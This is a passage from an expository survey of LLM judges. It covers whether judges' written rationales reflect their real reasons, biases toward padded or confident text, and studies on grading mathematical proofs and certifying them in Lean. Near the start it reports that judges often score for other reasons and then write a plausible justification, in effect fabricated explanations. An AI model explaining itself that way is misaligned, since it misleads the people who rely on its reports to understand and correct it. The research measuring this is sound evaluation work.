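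We don't know whether scoring by skill reduces self-preference. Ye and colleagues tested only the effect of length, though they noticed that on some skills GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's style to Bard's when the human raters did not. Separate scores probably can't help with shared errors, since a judge that accepts a false rule when scoring correctness will also accept it when scoring robustness.

### Is the rationale the reason for the score?

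A judge's rationale could help reveal these biases if it gave the actual reason for the score, but the judge might score for some other reason and then write a plausible justification. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five small open judges. In most of the tests, a judge compared two summaries with the same content in different words, so the right verdict was a tie.

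The researchers then added cues that should make no difference. They labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program, and sometimes swapped the labels. In other tests they padded one summary or made it sound more confident. The judges worked in three ways:

- **Direct verdict:** choose a summary and explain the choice briefly.
- **Criteria:** consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then choose.
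- **Evidence first:** write notes on each criterion with quotations, then score from those notes alone, with no changes allowed.

The ranges cover the five judges:

| | Direct verdict | Criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a tie when there were no labels | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict after swapped labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift toward the padded summary, in percentage points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
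| Shift toward the more confident summary, in percentage points | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echoed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Padding adds no information, so an explanation that praises a padded summary for its detail is an excuse. The label results are less clear. Correct labels moved the direct verdicts toward the summary the labels favored, but swapped labels hardly moved the verdicts the other way, so the judges weren't simply trusting the labels. Some judges may also have changed their verdicts because the researchers asked a second time, though the locked notes made this less likely.

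In Tapwal and colleagues' study, judges that used criteria were the most easily swayed by padding, whereas in FLASK's padding test, finer rubrics made scores more stable. The choice of criteria may explain the difference. Ye and colleagues left out completeness, a criterion under which a judge can easily reward extra words, but Tapwal and colleagues included it among their four. They also used much smaller models than GPT-4, tested only summaries, and reported no confidence intervals.

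The order in which the judge writes its verdict and explanation also matters. In the direct-verdict prompt, the verdict comes first, so the explanation can't have caused it. FLASK's judge writes its rationale first, so the rationale can influence the score, but it may not. Mistral-Small 3.2, for instance, wrote a specific rationale for each research proposal and still gave nearly all of them the same score.

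We can test whether a fault the judge named lowered a logic score by fixing that fault and having the judge grade the response again. For example, the judge gave the response about a, b and c a 4 for robustness because it ignored 1 × 5 × 10. We can add a sentence explaining that each sum must be at least 2, since the numbers are positive. If the score rises to 5, the missing case was probably the reason for the lower score. If it stays at 4, the fault was real, but something else was keeping the score down.

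## Grading mathematical proofs

The response about a, b and c reached the right answer, 6, without ruling out the factors 1, 5 and 10. If the task had been to prove that a + b + c = 6, every response would end with the right conclusion, because the task states it, and the judge would have only the steps to grade. Proofs are therefore the most direct test of whether an LLM judge can assess logical robustness. They also set a stricter standard than FLASK's rubric, since an unexplained jump in a proof is a fault even if the claim is true, and the rubric doesn't clearly cover missing justification.

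Some proof problems also ask for an answer, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the proof is valid. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six models. Thirteen people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), or nearly qualified for it, marked the proofs right or wrong. On 112 problems with definite answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 found the right answer about equally often. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Scoring only logical correctness would have hidden this difference.

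### What the grader receives and returns

A proof grader needs the problem and the proof. It may also get one or more reference solutions and a marking scheme, which is a checklist with points for each stage of the argument. Its output is usually a whole number from 0 to 7, the scale used at the IMO. For the problem about a, b and c, a marking scheme might be (this one is invented):

| Step | Points |
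|---|---|
| Factors the left side to get (a + b)(b + c)(c + a) = 50 | 3 |
| Shows that each sum is at least 2, so the sums must be 2, 5 and 5 | 3 |
| Adds the sums to get a + b + c = 6 | 1 |

The response with the missing case would get 4 out of 7. A judge without the scheme might consider the gap trivial and give the response a 6 or 7.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) used schemes like this to test LLM judges on 435 proofs, one each from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for 145 competition problems. Gemini wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes good. The schemes also limit the points a proof can earn. For example, the scheme for a problem about the roots of a polynomial allows at most 5 points if the proof of a key lemma is flawed, and none for checking particular examples.

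Three experts graded the proofs with the same schemes but could give full credit for other valid methods. When two of them graded the same proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

### What references and marking schemes add

This table gives the average distance, in points, between each judge's scores and the experts':

| Judge | Problem and proof only | Reference added | Scheme added | Both added |
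|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The scheme helped every judge more than the reference did. Only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone, and the other five did slightly worse. Ma and colleagues' final grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 gradings that use both texts. Its average error is 0.93 points, and 77.7% of its scores are within a point of the experts'.

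Part of the gain came from the judges and experts using the same scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference and a newly written scheme instead, its error was 1.16 or 1.20 points, depending on which model wrote the scheme. The new schemes kept only a third to a half of the improvement over the reference alone. The experts could also read an AI-written assessment before grading, which may have raised agreement.

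Judges score proofs too high without the extra texts. On average, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points above the experts when it was given only the problem and the proof, and 0.01 points below them when it was also given both texts. The difference was largest for weak proofs. On proofs scored from 0 to 2, o3 gave 1.7 points more without the texts than with them. On proofs scored from 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points less without the texts.

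These last two figures compare o3 with itself, not with the experts, and Ma and colleagues don't specify whose scores they used to sort the proofs. If they used the better-informed o3's scores, chance would explain part of both differences, because a proof that gets an unusually low score in one grading tends to get a higher one in the next.

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found the same leniency in Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model graded solutions to 2025 olympiad problems in one step and without a reference, it almost never gave less than 3 points. Its average error was 2.32 points, whereas giving every solution the average human score would have produced an error of 1.87. Its scores still correlated fairly well with the human ones (Pearson correlation of 0.66), so the correlation alone would not have revealed its leniency.

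To fix this, Mahdavi and colleagues had the model group several reference solutions by approach and pick the group closest to the solution it was grading. The model then divided that approach into steps and distributed 7 points among them. A matching reference alone lowered the error only to 2.27, while the derived marking scheme lowered it to 1.49 and a version that gave points for proving intermediate results lowered it to 1.26. Averaging repeated gradings did not consistently improve most versions.

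References mattered much less when judges only had to mark proofs right or wrong. In Dekoninck and colleagues' test, adding the official solution changed accuracy from 89.3% to 89.0% for GPT-5, from 85.4% to 82.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 83.1% to 85.9% for o3, all within the margin of error. A judge can reject a proof for one fatal mistake, which it can often find by reading the proof alone. But to award 2 points rather than 4, the judge has to know how much of the problem remains unsolved, which is hard if it can't solve the problem itself.

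With five votes, GPT-5's right-or-wrong verdicts matched the human ones 90.8% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (90.4%). Weaker judges did badly even on this easier task. GPT-4.1 was right 61.4% of the time, which is less accurate than rejecting every proof, since 64% of the proofs were wrong.

### Polished proofs with basic errors

Ma and colleagues also read the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without the reference and scheme differed most, by at least 4 points. Of these, 80% were polished proofs with fundamental logical errors. One, for a problem from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, relied on an inequality that fails for some of the numbers it is meant to cover. With the reference and scheme, o3 identified the error and gave the proof 1 point. Without them, it gave 7 and labelled the proof "essentially correct".

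The 80% would be more informative if we knew what share of the other proofs were also polished but wrong. That share may have been high, since language models usually write fluently and even the best of the three scored 6 or 7 on fewer than 30% of the problems.

A reference doesn't always prevent this mistake. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems. It receives a reference solution and grading guidelines. One problem concerns positive numbers x, y, z and t with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. A response combined this condition with a standard inequality,

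x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^(1/4),

and concluded that 8(xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt. This is like arguing that because 5 is more than 1 and 5 is more than 3, 1 must be more than 3. A counterexample is x = 20 with the other three numbers equal to 1. The condition holds, since 46 ≥ 20, but the conclusion would require 16.9 ≥ 20. The human expert gave the proof 0 points, while the automatic grader accepted the step.

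Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBench*, measured how often judges accept flawed proofs in university mathematics. They had 48 experts grade proofs by five models for 272 problems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted 0.9 or more as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The published pass and error rates for three of the seven judges imply these numbers for every 1,000 proofs:

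| Judge | Passed | Flawed proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 722 | 128 | 83 | 211 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 741 | 123 | 59 | 182 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 902 | 242 | 17 | 259 |

DeepSeek-V3 passes the number of proofs closest to the experts' 677, but only because more of its wrong passes are offset by wrong fails. GPT-5.2 Pro makes fewer errors but still passes 38% of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick passes 75%.

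Formatting explains little of this. Gonzalez and colleagues found a weak link between the density of typeset formulas and the grading of two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max. The correlations (about 0.16 and 0.17) would account for less than 3% of the variation, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such link. The structure of the argument is more likely to mislead judges. Ma and colleagues noticed that ProofGrader sometimes gave high scores to proofs that followed the layout of the marking scheme and had the expected lemmas in the expected places, even though the central claim was false.

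Judges may also be worse at detecting mistakes in their own proofs. In Dekoninck and colleagues' test, three of four models judged their own proofs less accurately than those of any other model. For example, o3 judged only 76.9% of its own proofs correctly. However, Gonzalez and colleagues controlled for proof quality and found almost no tendency for judges to favor models from the same family.

### Why averages agree and single grades do not

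Luong and colleagues' automatic grader looks much better when its scores are averaged for each model. They had it grade solutions by 14 public models and compared each model's average score with the average human experts gave it. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones.

Luong and colleagues also made a confusion matrix for all 840 solutions, counting how often each human grade coincided with each automatic one. The grader most commonly confused "incorrect" and "partial", so it often failed to tell a worthless attempt from one with some progress. They recommend having people verify individual grades.

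As with the solar-cell answers, grades that are too high and too low can cancel out in an average. We can estimate how much error an average hides. If a judge's errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, the correlation between model averages is roughly

r = s / √(s² + e²/n),

where s is the standard deviation of the models' true averages, e is the standard deviation of the judge's error on a single proof, and n is the number of proofs per model. The human averages on the basic problems have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation over 30 proofs would still be 0.97. But if those errors followed a bell curve, the judge would be more than a point off on about 60% of single proofs.

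The formula also implies that the correlation is lower when the models being compared have closer true averages. This may partly explain why Luong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.87 on the advanced problems for 170 of their internal systems, many of which were probably similar.

The harder test used 1,000 single solutions. The judges saw only the problem and the solution, and had to label each solution "correct", "almost", "partial" or "incorrect". Each label applied to about a quarter of the solutions. The best judge, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. The missing references and guidelines probably explain some of the contrast with 0.96, and averaging explains some of it too.

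Average grades are enough to rank models, but grading a student, rewarding a response in training or choosing the best of several proofs requires reliable individual grades. Ma and colleagues tested how well ProofGrader chooses the best proof by having o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave the proofs it chose an average of 4.14 points, while always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. When o3 only marked each proof right or wrong, the chosen proofs averaged 2.48, because these verdicts couldn't separate a proof worth 5 points from one worth 7.

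### Skipped steps and unfamiliar methods

Judges also give good proofs too little credit. ProofGrader scored 12.2% of proofs more than a point too low and 10.8% more than a point too high. One proof it scored too low contained a failed attempt followed by a successful one. The experts graded the final argument, but ProofGrader also deducted points for the abandoned one. In another case, a mislabeled point in a geometry proof led it to treat everything that followed as unproven.

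An unfamiliar method can have the same effect. In one geometry problem from Luong and colleagues' set, a response used an approach that appeared in neither the reference solution nor the guidelines. Its main lemma was false as stated because it omitted a condition, but it was easy to prove with the condition added, and the rest of the proof was complete. The human expert gave the response 6 points. The automatic grader correctly identified the lemma as false and gave the response 0. The grader's prompt made such errors larger because it allowed only scores of 0, 1, 6 and 7, which left no middle score for a flaw of uncertain severity.

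Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, compared a grader built from o3-mini with teaching assistants in an undergraduate course. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and the model each graded 30 students' answers to a proof question with five parts. The table gives how often each pair chose the same level on the rubric for the quality of the solution:

| Part | Both assistants | Graduate assistant and model | Undergraduate assistant and model |
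|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| B | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| C | 73.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| D | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| E | 93.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All parts | 86.7% | 67.3% | 62.7% |

When the two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with them, it had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than they did. The model also gave lower grades to students who skipped steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes to students whose method differed from the instructor's. Agreement was lowest on part E, perhaps because the later parts depended on the earlier ones and the assistants made allowances for mistakes carried forward. The percentages may not hold elsewhere, since they come from one question in one course, graded by a small model.

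Gonzalez and colleagues found similar strictness in complex analysis, where DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did on the scale from 0 to 1. Unlike the judges, the experts accepted routine steps in standard integrals without an explanation. But in combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high.

Leniency toward polished proofs and harshness toward brief ones could have the same cause. A judge that can't determine whether a step is valid may instead check whether the proof explains it. Language models tend to explain everything, including their false steps, while students and experts leave out what they consider obvious. None of these studies tested this explanation directly. Researchers could test it by shortening a sound proof and lengthening a flawed one, without changing either argument, and having the judge grade both again.

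Instructions to accept other methods help only some judges. With Ma and colleagues' flexible instructions, o3's average error was 0.96 points, compared with 1.10 when it had to follow the marking scheme literally. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the literal instructions, because the flexible ones made them more generous.

A judge may also barely respond to a change in the rubric. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalized using advanced theorems without proof, and the correlation between its grades and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts hadn't used that rubric, so a judge that followed it closely should have agreed with them noticeably less.

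### What a proof checker settles

With a proof checker, graders don't have to decide how much explanation is enough. Lean, the best-known one, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from axioms and earlier results. A confident tone or familiar layout doesn't affect the result. In the problem about a, b and c, Lean wouldn't accept the step from a product of 50 to the sums 2, 5 and 5 unless the proof had excluded 1, 5 and 10.

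Proofs in Lean have to be written in its own language, which held models back in 2025. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best specialized model solved less than 19% of a set of Putnam problems in Lean, while human graders accepted almost 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary written proofs for a sample of the same set.

Scientific American reports that an internal OpenAI model has since proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. In rare cases, they give a fluid infinite speed at some points. OpenAI certified the proof in Lean.

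The certificate shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, so nobody has to check the formal argument for errors. According to Scientific American, it "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct.

Lean can't determine whether the formal statement matches the original question. Suppose someone formalizes the problem about a, b and c but types 151 instead of 150. The left side of the equation is always a multiple of 3, so no whole numbers satisfy the new condition. The claim that a + b + c = 6 whenever the condition holds is then true only because the condition never holds. Lean would accept a proof of this claim, and also a proof that a + b + c = 7 under the same condition. For a result like the one about fluids, a mathematician has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses to confirm that they express the original question.

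Checking the translation is still far less work than checking the whole proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, describes a release that lists its twelve main formal statements and the axioms behind each. A reader can start with those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The axioms matter because a valid proof can still rest on an extra assumption.

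A Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. The written proof may skip a case that the Lean proof handles, or contain a false step that the Lean proof avoids. A human or an LLM judge still has to grade the written proof if its reasoning matters, for example because mathematicians will learn from it.

Many proofs have no formal version. In February 2026, OpenAI had an internal model attempt the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. If the problem is still open, an LLM judge also lacks a reference solution and a marking scheme based on one, so it has to grade from the problem and the proof alone. All six of Ma and colleagues' judges were least accurate and most generous under that condition.
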